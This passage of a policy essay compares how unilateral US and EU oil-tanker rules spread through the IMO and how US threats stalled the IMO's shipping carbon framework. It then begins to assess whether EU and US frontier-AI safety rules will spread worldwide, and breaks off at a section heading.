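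But these facts explain why owners changed their ships, not why governments changed a treaty. An owner who fears a lawsuit in Alaska may order a double hull without any IMO rule. American liability law was also unilateral, since OPA 90 and the state laws both went beyond the international system. The United States therefore acted alone whether liability or section 4115 had the greater effect.

### What the United States got in 1973 and 1978

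The IMO had worked on tanker design long before the Exxon Valdez, partly because of earlier American pressure. In 1972 Congress told the Coast Guard to write design rules for tankers, including foreign ones, but to allow time for an international agreement first. The American delegation asked the 1973 conference that adopted MARPOL to require double bottoms on new tankers, but it refused.

The 1973 MARPOL conference agreed to require segregated ballast tanks, rather than double bottoms, on new tankers of 70,000 tonnes deadweight or more. Most of the oil that ships put into the sea came from routine operations, including the discharge of dirty ballast water from cargo tanks. Segregated tanks addressed that source, while double bottoms addressed accidents, which released less oil. The American threat to act alone was also vague, because Congress had not set a hull standard of its own. By 1976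 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified even this weaker version, and they had less than 1 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage between them.

The tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Massachusetts in December 1976, during a winter of tanker accidents in and around American waters. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced plans to require double bottoms on new tankers calling at American ports and segregated ballast on existing ones, and he called for an international conference. The conference met in February 1978.

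The conference lowered the threshold for segregated ballast to 20,000 tonnes for new crude carriers and required the tanks to be placed in protective positions. Existing crude carriers could wash their tanks with crude oil instead of fitting new ballast tanks. The conference again rejected double bottoms and compromised on protective placement, which gave some of the same protection using tanks that the ships needed anyway. The United States accepted these terms. MARPOL, as changed in 1978, came into force in 1983.

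The United States therefore got more by making a specific threat after a spill at home than it had by making a request, but it still did not get double bottoms, which it had asked for twice. The administration could trade double bottoms for something else in 1978, but it had no such freedom in 1992 because Congress had already set the rule in law. The other delegations knew that American ports would require double hulls whatever the committee decided. That may be why the committee finally adopted double hulls, although the Exxon Valdez spill had also made hull design a much bigger political issue.

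### Why a port rule might spread

The economist Scott Barrett has a theory of why technical standards spread when promises to pollute less do not. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) compares two games. In the ordinary cooperation game, each player who contributes pays $c$, and every player gains $b$ from each contribution. Because $c$ is larger than $b$, nobody contributes, though all would be better off if everyone did.

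In the tipping game, the players adopt a common standard. Adopters still gain $b$ from each adopter, but outsiders gain only a smaller amount, $\alpha$. Adopters also pay an extra cost $d$, because a fixed standard is rarely the cheapest way to reach a goal. Adopting pays once the number of other adopters exceeds

$$\tau = \frac{c + d - b}{b - \alpha}.$$

With $c = 5$, $d = 2$, $b = 2$ and $\alpha = 0$, the tipping point is 2.5, so a player gains by adopting once three others have.

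Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five people, who voted four times on which game to play and played five rounds after each vote. Every group that chose the tipping game reached full participation. When the standard carried no extra cost, all the groups soon chose the tipping game. When the extra cost, $d$, was 2, half of them stayed with the cooperation game and earned less. The experiment shows that people can coordinate on a standard, but the five players in each group were equals, unlike port states.

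Barrett and Dannenberg restrict $\alpha$ to zero or above, but for old tankers it was probably negative, which makes the tipping point easier to reach. Every port that closed to single hulls sent more of them to the ports still open. The Commission reasoned this way about OPA 90 in 2000, as did Senator McCain about the EU's ban in 2003. If $\alpha$ is −1 in the example, the tipping point drops from 2.5 to about 1.7, so two earlier adopters are enough.

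An owner ordering a new ship expects to trade it for about 25 years, and each large port that demands a double hull lowers what a single-hull ship can expect to earn. The incentive is weaker for a ship already afloat. Its owner has paid for it, and can charge less and send it wherever ports still accept it, as owners of old supertankers on the US Gulf run were doing in 2002. Tipping therefore explains the switch in new building better than the retirement of old ships, for which governments still needed a treaty with deadlines. It also cannot fully explain the global rule of 1992, when double hulls made up at most a tenth of the fleet and the United States was the only large importer to require them.

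In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett explains that trade sanctions against non-members can make every country want to join a treaty once enough others have, even though members are still tempted to do less than it requires. MARPOL has a similar rule against favouring outsiders. Its parties must treat ships from non-party countries no more favourably than their own, so an owner gains little by registering outside the treaty. Parties are still tempted to do less than MARPOL requires, and the lax surveys of the Erika are an example. Trade measures can also backfire. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), Barrett and Dannenberg found in the laboratory that linking trade to cooperation could help or hurt, depending on how much was at stake in trade.

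In *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argues that a domestic rule can turn environmentalists and industry from opponents into allies, because firms that must obey the rule want foreign rivals to obey it too. She expects pressure on another country to adopt the rule to succeed most often when the United States can credibly threaten to restrict imports and is a dominant market for that country.

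The market-power part of DeSombre's argument fits tankers well, since closing a port to a ship works much like an import ban. The industry part fits less well. OPA 90 applied to every flag, so foreign ships had no advantage over American ones on voyages to the United States, and the Jones Act kept them out of domestic trade. Intertanko, the main group representing independent owners, spent 1990 to 1992 trying to loosen the international rule. The closest case to DeSombre's coalition came in 2003, when Robert Cowen, whose company had already bought 28 double-hull tankers, asked senators to shut out old single-hull ones. But he wanted a stricter American law, and the IMO was about to act anyway.

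For Europe, the link between institutions may matter more than industry. van Leeuwen and Kern (2013), in *The External Dimension of European Union Marine Governance*, treat the EU and the IMO as parts of one "decentralized institutional complex", in which rules made in one body affect the other. Ringbom describes a legal channel for this. Under a doctrine that the European Court of Justice set out in the early 1970s, member states lose the power to negotiate separately on a subject once the EU legislates on it. An EU tanker law therefore threatened shipowners and also obliged the member states to bargain as a bloc. Their fifteen votes were far short of the two thirds needed to adopt an amendment, but no other group had as many.

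### Conditions the tanker cases share

Several things were true each time a government got the IMO to tighten its tanker rules, in 1978, 1992, 2001 and 2003:

- A spill, or a run of them, had recently hit that government's own coast.
- It controlled ports that tanker owners could not easily do without.
- Port officials could check the rule from a ship's papers or by looking at its tanks.
- Shipyards already knew how to build what the rule required.
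- The government took its demand to the IMO within months, and there was already a treaty text to amend.
- The IMO's version gave other countries more time or a cheaper alternative, such as crude oil washing in 1978, the mid-deck tanker in 1992 and flag-state extensions in 2003.

The United States failed in 1973, when it had the ports and the technology but had made no specific threat and had not just suffered a disaster like the Argo Merchant. One failure compared with four successes cannot show which of these conditions are necessary. Some may be permanent features of the oil trade.

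Of the possible causes, the spill is the hardest to separate from the others. Ringbom observes that the EU mostly stopped challenging the IMO's rules with new ones of its own in the decade before 2016, when there was no major shipping accident in EU waters. He thinks the enlargement of the EU and closer technical contact between its governments also contributed. No government in the tanker cases acted alone without a spill, so these cases don't provide the cleanest test of whether unilateral action works by itself.

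### What could refute the claim

The claim that national action caused the global rule is strongest for the 1992 rule on new ships and weakest for the 2001 dates. IMO papers from before August 1990 could disprove the claim for the American case if they showed that another government already had wide support for a double-hull rule. The record of MEPC 45, in October 2000, could disprove it for the first European case if most delegations had settled on faster dates for reasons unrelated to the Commission's plan.

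Shipyard order books would help show why owners switched to double hulls. If owners who never traded to the United States ordered them between 1990 and 1993 as often as those who did, access to American ports was not the reason.

The delegates' own explanations are of limited help. The IMO's summary of the general discussion in July 2003 lists many reasons for supporting or resisting the European plan, including the age of the ships, the 2010 peak and the needs of countries exporting heavy crude, but not a wish to avoid a regional ban. Diplomats have little reason to put on record that they voted under pressure, however, and several delegations welcomed the EU's decision to bring its proposal to the IMO, which suggests they had the alternative in mind.

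## What happens when a great power objects to a regional rule for ships

Governments that disliked the American and European tanker rules protested, reserved their positions or asked for exemptions. As far as is known, none of them threatened to punish a country for voting to require double hulls. When the EU used its own rules to push for a global rule on greenhouse gases from ships, the United States threatened to punish countries that voted for one. By December 2026 the IMO had twice postponed the global rule, which 63 governments had voted for.

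### Europe's carbon price and fuel rule

The EU's emissions trading system (ETS) caps the carbon dioxide from power plants, factories and airlines, and companies must hand over one permit for each tonne they emit. On 1 January 2024, the EU extended the system to cargo and passenger ships of 5,000 gross tons and over under any flag. Like the tanker bans, the extension relies legally on a government's right to set conditions for entering its ports.

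Shipping companies need permits for all the emissions from voyages between two EU ports and from time at berth, but for only half the emissions from a voyage between an EU port and a port elsewhere. The EU leaves the other half to the country at the other end. A ship that burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil between Houston and Rotterdam releases about 3,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the company needs about 1,560 permits. These would cost about €122,000 at the 17 July 2026 price of €78.58, reported in Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). The EU phased in the charge, requiring permits for 40 per cent of the covered emissions for 2024, 70 per cent for 2025 and all of them from 2026.

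A second law, FuelEU Maritime, has applied since 1 January 2025 to ships of the same size, with the same full and half shares. It limits the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy a ship uses, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel. The limit started 2 per cent below the 2020 average and tightens to 6 per cent below it in 2030 and 80 per cent in 2050. If a ship exceeds the limit, its company pays a penalty on the excess or pools the ship with cleaner ones so that the group complies on average.

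### The offer to stand down

The EU presented these rules as a response to the IMO's slowness. In 2018 its lawmakers declared that either the IMO or the EU should act on shipping emissions from 2023. Under the 2023 law that brought ships into the ETS, the Commission must review the charge if the IMO adopts a global carbon price. If the IMO has not adopted an adequate one by 2028, the Commission must examine whether to charge for more than half the emissions on voyages to and from the rest of the world. Natalie Dobson, a scholar of international law, calls this the EU's "ultimatum strategy", in which the EU regulates foreign companies at its own border and offers to give way if the responsible international body acts.

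The EU had already tried this on airlines, with poor results. From January 2012 the ETS covered every flight into or out of an EU airport, over its whole distance. American airlines challenged the law and lost at the European Court of Justice. China barred its airlines from taking part without government approval and held up Airbus orders, and Congress gave the US transportation secretary the power to bar American airlines from complying. In November 2012 the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" on flights to and from other continents, so that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, could agree on a global measure. In 2016 the agency adopted CORSIA, a scheme, voluntary for countries until 2027, in which airlines buy credits to offset growth in their emissions. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025)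 reports that critics call CORSIA ineffective and reliant on cheap offsets, and its comparison implies that the credits cost about $4 a tonne in 2022. The EU's pressure therefore produced a global scheme far weaker than its own, and the EU went on exempting most long-distance flights. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to add more air routes to the ETS, according to A&O Shearman's *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (2026).

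### How the Net-Zero Framework would price emissions

In 2023 the IMO's members agreed unanimously that international shipping should reach net-zero emissions "by or around" 2050, but they did not decide how to enforce this. More than 60 governments, and the International Chamber of Shipping, whose members run over 80 per cent of commercial ships, came to favour a levy on every tonne emitted. The shipowners suggested $20 a tonne, the EU $100 and the Pacific islands at least $150. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others preferred a fuel standard with tradable credits, arguing that a flat levy would hurt developing countries' exports and raise food prices.

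The compromise, which the IMO calls the Net-Zero Framework, grew out of a proposal from Singapore and would add a chapter to MARPOL's annex on air pollution. It would set two targets for the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy, counted from the production of the fuel onwards, as in FuelEU Maritime (IMO, 2025). The easier target would be 4 per cent below the reference intensity in 2028 and 30 per cent below it by 2035. The harder one would be 17 per cent below in 2028 and 43 per cent below by 2035. For emissions above the easier target, the owner would buy "remedial units" at $380 a tonne or spare credits from cleaner ships. For emissions between the two targets, the price would be $100 a tonne.

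A ship that keeps burning ordinary fuel oil at the reference intensity would therefore pay, for each tonne it emits in 2028,

$$0.04 \times 380 + 0.13 \times 100 = 28.2 \text{ dollars}.$$

The same calculation gives $127 for 2035 if prices don't change. In its first year, the global charge would be well below the €79 per tonne that a ship pays in the ETS between two European ports, and below the €39 or so it effectively pays on other voyages, where the half share applies. But the global charge would apply worldwide to ships over 5,000 gross tons, which emit 85 per cent of the carbon dioxide from international shipping.

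Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the framework to raise $11 to 12 billion a year at first. The money would go into an IMO fund that rewards ships using very clean fuels and helps poorer countries with the transition. The researchers also estimated that the measures would cut emissions by 10 per cent from 2008 levels by 2030, half of what the IMO's strategy requires.

The committee approved the framework on 11 April 2025, fifteen months after ships entered the ETS. The IMO took about as long to follow the tanker rules, but the timing is weak evidence of European influence because the 2023 agreement had already scheduled the decision for 2025. Aoife O'Leary, a lawyer who runs the campaign group Opportunity Green, told Gabbatiss that because the EU already had its own fuel standard, the IMO was never likely to agree on anything more ambitious.

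### From approval to postponement

Midway through MEPC 83, in April 2025, the United States walked out and called the proposed carbon prices "blatantly unfair", but its absence made little difference. Saudi Arabia called for a vote, which is unusual at a body that prefers consensus, and lost 63 to 16. Another 25 delegations abstained, including Pacific island states that wanted something stronger. Like the tanker rules, the framework would take effect by tacit acceptance, sixteen months after formal adoption, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025).

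In the six months before the expected vote on adopting the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework, the United States pressed other countries not to support it. In August, four members of President Trump's cabinet declared that the United States would accept no environmental agreement that "unduly or unfairly" burdened it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). On 10 October, the State Department threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for the framework, according to Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Department of State*. The threatened measures included sanctions and visa limits, according to Shakil and Baertlein's *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan* (2025). The administration also threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero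 Framework* (2025). The day before the expected vote, Trump attacked the framework online as a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping".

At the extraordinary session of 14 to 17 October, opponents also objected to the procedure. According to Bureau Veritas, a classification society, the sharpest division was over a proposal to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, which takes far longer. On the last day the committee voted to adjourn for a year. Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell (2025) write that Singapore, whose proposal had been the basis of the compromise, moved the adjournment and that Saudi Arabia asked for the vote. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*, an account by CIMAC, the engine makers' association.

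The two votes look somewhat like an experiment, because the text, the cost of clean fuel and the harm from emissions were the same in April and October, while the threats were new. Many delegates reserved their positions after Trump's post, and Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping interests, threatened to break with the EU's common position.

But the April and October votes were on different questions, and different groups took part. Approving a draft for circulation, as in April, commits a government to very little, whereas adoption begins the process of making a rule binding. Only parties to the air pollution annex may vote on amending it, and the IMO counted 108 of them in April 2025. The April tally of 104 delegations fits within that number, but the October tally comes to 127. If both counts are right, nearly twenty of the governments that took part in the October vote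 to delay could not have voted on the framework itself. Some governments may also have voted for delay to save the framework. According to The Maritime Executive, supporters saw a strong chance of losing an adoption vote, which would have killed the measure.

The voting rules helped the objectors because just over a third of the parties voting can block adoption, and a postponement needs only a simple majority.

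### The second postponement

The Trump administration then tried to end the framework. *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt 2026) describes a draft State Department cable that called on the IMO to stop considering the framework before discussing anything else. In an accompanying position paper, the administration ruled out any "financial penalty, carbon tax or multilateral fund" in a replacement, opposed penalties on liquefied natural gas, and argued that regional schemes such as the EU's ETS would have to end. Europe had offered to adjust its own rule in return for a global carbon price, but the administration wanted it to give up the rule and accept a global measure without a price.

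Liberia, Panama and Argentina offered an alternative with no direct carbon fee. Liberia and Panama mattered because they have large ship registers, and the tonnage test lets parties with big fleets block an amendment even after it is adopted.

In spring 2026 the committee met again and set up a working group to look for agreement. According to Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, the framework remained the only agreed basis for further talks after that meeting. The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). But on 30 November, the first day of MEPC 85, the committee decided not to hold it, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026).

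The committee instead produced a compromise outline, which delegates approved in the closing plenary, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline replaces the two emissions targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date, and sets no figures for it. It also adds an "invest compliance option", based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Under this option, a company that misses its target could put money into projects that cut shipping emissions, and possibly earn a return, without paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how this would work.

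Other accounts of the week are more positive. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, spoke of tangible progress, and the European Commission said that states had agreed on measures to cut emissions, though it avoided the name Net-Zero Framework. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) stresses that most countries still backed the two-level target and the fund. But governments have not adopted the rules. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that if governments adopt them in 2027, the rules could enter into force in 2029, with 2030 as the first year of compliance, two years later than originally planned.

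### Europe keeps its rules

The EU did not retreat as it had with airlines. On 17 July 2026, between the two postponements, the Commission proposed keeping shipping in the ETS and adding general cargo and offshore vessels of 400 to 5,000 gross tons from 2029, according to inforMARE's *EU maritime ETS, the European Commission partially accepts the requests of shipowners* (2026). EU governments and lawmakers still have to negotiate the final text.

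The proposal keeps the offer to the IMO in a more practical form. If the IMO adopts a measure, the Commission would have eighteen months to assess it, and a "deduction mechanism" would let companies hand over fewer permits where the IMO already charges for the same emissions. Schonhardt cites Agathe Peigney of the campaign group Transport & Environment, who says the EU could change its treatment of shipping only if the global measure were at least as strong as its own. Each weakening of the IMO text is therefore awkward for Europe, because a weaker global rule would bring shipowners less relief from the EU's rules and give them less reason to support it.

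Shipowners badly want that relief. Before the December meeting, nine international shipping organisations called for a single global framework. They feared paying more than once for the same emissions, according to Cyprus Mail's *Shipping climate deal under strain as IMO talks resume in London* (2026). Large container lines also favoured a global rule, though some of the biggest oil tanker companies had "grave concerns". German owners complained in December that European rules distorted competition. DeSombre expects a domestic rule to create a similar coalition, in which regulated firms lobby for everyone else to face the same burden. The coalition was much stronger here than in the tanker cases, but the IMO still did not adopt the rule.

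The port charge could also divert traffic. A container ship from Asia could stop at a port just outside the EU so that the ETS covers only the short last leg into Europe. The EU has therefore told shipping companies to ignore stops at Tanger Med in Morocco and Port Said East in Egypt when they work out where a voyage began, and the Commission wants the power to list more ports. The port operators' federation FEPORT doubts this will catch every route, according to inforMARE's *Revision of the EU ETS, the maritime sector is divided* (2026).

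### Why carbon was harder than hulls

The framework would at first add about as much to the cost of shipping oil as the second hull did, so cost explains less of the difference between the two cases than one might expect. Suppose a supertanker carries 2 million barrels from the Persian Gulf to Rotterdam, returns empty and burns 4,000 tonnes of fuel on the round trip. That produces about 15,000 tonnes of emissions, including those from producing the fuel. At $28 a tonne, the framework would add about 21 cents a barrel in 2028. The second hull added about 10 cents in the 1990s, or roughly 20 cents in today's money. By 2035 the carbon charge would approach a dollar a barrel if owners did not change fuel.

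Where the money goes matters more. An owner paid a shipyard for a second hull and recovered the cost from customers, so there was no fund for a hostile government to attack. Under the framework, owners would pay billions of dollars a year into a fund run by a UN body, partly for the benefit of other countries. The draft American cable rejected that fund outright, and Dominguez has left open the possibility of dropping it.

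The harm is also harder to see, and it spreads worldwide. Double hulls in Alaskan waters protect Alaska, whereas a cleaner ship on the Rotterdam run protects everyone a little, including countries that refuse to join. In Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping model, the tipping point rises as outsiders share more of the benefit. It was 2.5 adopters in the earlier example, where outsiders gained nothing. If outsiders get 1.5 of the 2 units that members gain, it rises to 10, and if they get both units, no number of adopters is enough. A shared fuel standard does give members some benefits that outsiders don't get, such as credit for clean fuel in every port, but these are probably not enough on their own to bring in the rest of the world.

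American tactics changed because American interests had changed. In 1992 Washington could opt out of the IMO's tanker rules without harming its own interests. Opting out of the Net-Zero Framework would not have let the Trump administration avoid the charge. Foreign ships carry much of America's trade, and their flag states would still have collected the charge on a voyage to Houston. American ships would have faced it in foreign ports, because MARPOL bars its members from treating outsiders' ships more favourably. The United States could avoid the cost only by stopping other countries from adopting the rule.

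The United States could apply pressure that had little to do with ships. The EU's leverage comes from its ports, and a shipowner can weigh the value of calling there against the cost of complying. Tariffs and visa bans affect a whole economy. A government that cared a little about shipping emissions and a lot about exports to America had good reason to vote for delay, whatever it thought of the framework. None of the conditions that the successful tanker cases share would have protected the EU against this pressure, because no opponent in those cases used it.

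The threats helped to delay the global measure, but the European charge is still in force and the Commission is trying to widen it, so the dispute does not prove that retaliation always defeats a regional rule. One case also cannot separate the effect of the threats from that of the fund, the rising price and the long-standing opposition of oil exporters, which all worked against the global measure too.

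The October 2025 adjournment also delayed a plan for an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, which limits sulphur, nitrogen oxides and soot from ships up to 200 miles off the coasts from Portugal to Greenland. The committee adopted it at the next session, in spring 2026, and it enters into force in September 2027. The rule makes ships burn cleaner fuel near Europe to protect the health of people living there. Unlike the carbon plan, it sets no price on emissions and creates no fund. So the IMO could still tighten pollution rules for ships in European waters while the carbon dispute went on.

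## The case that European or American AI rules will spread

The United States could delay the carbon charge on ships because the charge needed a vote at the IMO. Some rules spread without a vote. A company that must meet a strict rule in one large market may find it cheaper to meet the rule everywhere, and other governments may then copy a rule that companies already follow. This is the main reason to expect European or American AI rules to spread worldwide.

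Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the process the Brussels effect, which she defines as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets" (quoted in Greenleaf, *EU AI Act*). The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules abroad for their own reasons, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into law. Greenleaf adds that some EU laws also apply directly to companies abroad, and others influence foreign law through international agreements and technical standards.

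The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's privacy law of 2018. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere, though no federal law required this. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, adopted similar rules.

### Bradford's five conditions

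Bradford's theory sets five conditions for a market's rules to spread abroad. The market must be so large that companies won't abandon it. The regulator needs the knowledge and powers to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would have no new standard to apply abroad. Customers must be unable to move out of the regulator's reach. It must also be expensive for companies to make a different version of the product for each market.

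Siegmann and Anderljung made the last condition more exact. A company that has decided to stay in Europe will sell its EU-compliant version everywhere if

$$R_c - V_c > R_n - V_n - F - D.$$

$R_c$ and $R_n$ are what the company would earn outside Europe from the compliant and the non-compliant version, and $V_c$ and $V_n$ are the running costs of complying with each. $F$ is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and $D$ is the cost of maintaining two versions.

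Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could earn $10 billion a year outside Europe from a non-compliant model. A compliant version would lose 2 per cent of those sales and cost $20 million more to run, while keeping two versions would cost $300 million. If other countries have no rules, $F$ is zero. Selling the compliant version everywhere would leave $9.78 billion and keeping both would leave $9.70 billion, so the developer would follow the European rule worldwide. If the compliant version lost 4 per cent of sales, selling it everywhere would leave only $9.58 billion, and the developer would keep two versions.

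### How tankers and frontier models score

Tankers met most of the conditions. Owners could not easily do without European or American ports, and officials could check a hull from the ship's papers. Refineries and motorists could not move to another country to avoid the rule. However, the American offshore exemption weakened the rule for the largest tankers.

Meeting different hull standards in different ports was costly with a single tanker but not with a fleet. A tanker's hull cannot change between ports, so an owner ordering one had to choose a single or double hull. But an owner with several ships could send the double-hulled ones to Rotterdam and the others to Lagos.

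For frontier models, Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 per cent or more, citing estimates of up to 22 per cent. That is smaller than the EU's share of shipping, but the EU is still a market of about 450 million people, and a few multinational companies dominate the AI industry. To show why the multinationals matter, they compare EU rules for chemicals, which spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, with EU rules for metals, which did not spread, because most metal companies are regional.

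The United States is in a stronger position than Europe, if it chooses to use it. The EU has only the power of a port state over OpenAI or Anthropic. The US government could act as both port state and flag state, because the companies sell there and are based there.

The cost of varying a frontier model between countries depends on the rule. Developers spend most of their money on training one model, which then serves customers in every country, so testing it for dangerous abilities covers all of them. A developer would gain nothing by guarding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in Dublin if thieves could copy them in California. Siegmann and Anderljung call changes to the foundations of a system "early forking", and they expect rules that require it to spread furthest. A rule about a label or a warning changes only the surface, so a company can apply it to Europeans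 alone. *Can the European Union Influence Global Standard-Setting in AI?* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2024) similarly predicted that global models would carry EU rules abroad, but systems tailored to one country would not.

| Condition | Oil tankers | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Strong for both the EU and the US | Strong for the US, fairly strong for the EU |
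| Capable regulator | Strong: papers show the type of hull | Mixed: the EU has new powers but depends on companies for information |
| Stricter rules | Strong: earlier final dates than MARPOL | Strong for the EU, weak for the US federal government |
| Customers who cannot move | Strong, apart from offshore unloading | Fairly strong, though developers can delay a European release |
| Products costly to vary | Strong for one ship, weak for a fleet | Strong for testing and security, weak for surface features |

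New rules can also reach frontier models faster than they reached tankers, because developers replace their leading models within a year or two, whereas owners kept tankers for decades. The AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, but few customers will still be using those models by then.

### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market even when the developer is based elsewhere, as Mondaq's *AI Act Beyond The EU* explains. It places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious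 incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into procedures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, writes that the safety and security chapter requires a developer to report, for each model, how it tested the model, under what conditions outsiders attacked it, and how it judged the risks.

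Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in another way. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, who represents such companies before the office, found its approach before August very cooperative.

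KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which is the act's closest equivalent to barring a tanker from port.

### What American states require

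The United States has no comparable federal law, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

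New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought most of its terms close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

Other legislators have borrowed California's terms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill with the same computing threshold and almost the same revenue threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back.

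The closest copy of California's rules is a 269-page federal draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California uses the same thresholds, and the draft also borrows its phrases "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives the draft's deadlines for reporting incidents, which match California's. The draft went further than California on audits. Licensed outsiders would check each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff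 and systems.

| Rule | Models covered | Large developers | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No revenue threshold | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
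| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah, HB 286 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue of at least $500 million | 15 days | Failed |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> in the later bill | Revenue over $500 million | 15 days or 24 hours | Not passed |

The American threshold is ten times the European one, so any model that crosses the American threshold also crosses the European one. A developer that sells such a model in Europe therefore already has to produce much of what California requires, which lowers the cost of complying with both sets of rules.

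### Attempts to override the states

For a year, the main attempts to stop state AI laws have come from the executive branch (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. None of these measures is a statute. Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker law based on notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

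Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but would have let them regulate how people use the models. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) quotes Trahan's office as saying that the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

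In November Trahan revised the plan to set a floor that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Obernolte had not signed on by the end of the month, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the states as still acting without a comprehensive federal law on 2 December.

Congress settled a similar dispute over oil in OPA 90, which let states keep their own stricter liability rules for spills. But in United States v. Locke (2000), the Supreme Court struck down Washington State's rules for tanker crews and operations, and confirmed that states could not regulate tanker design either. The June draft divided authority over AI between the states and the federal government in much the same way. A single federal rule would help anyone who wants an American rule to spread, because the United States could take it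 to other governments, as it did with double hulls.

In September 2026, the Trump administration announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, so it gives a foreign government little to copy.

### Evidence that the rules are spreading

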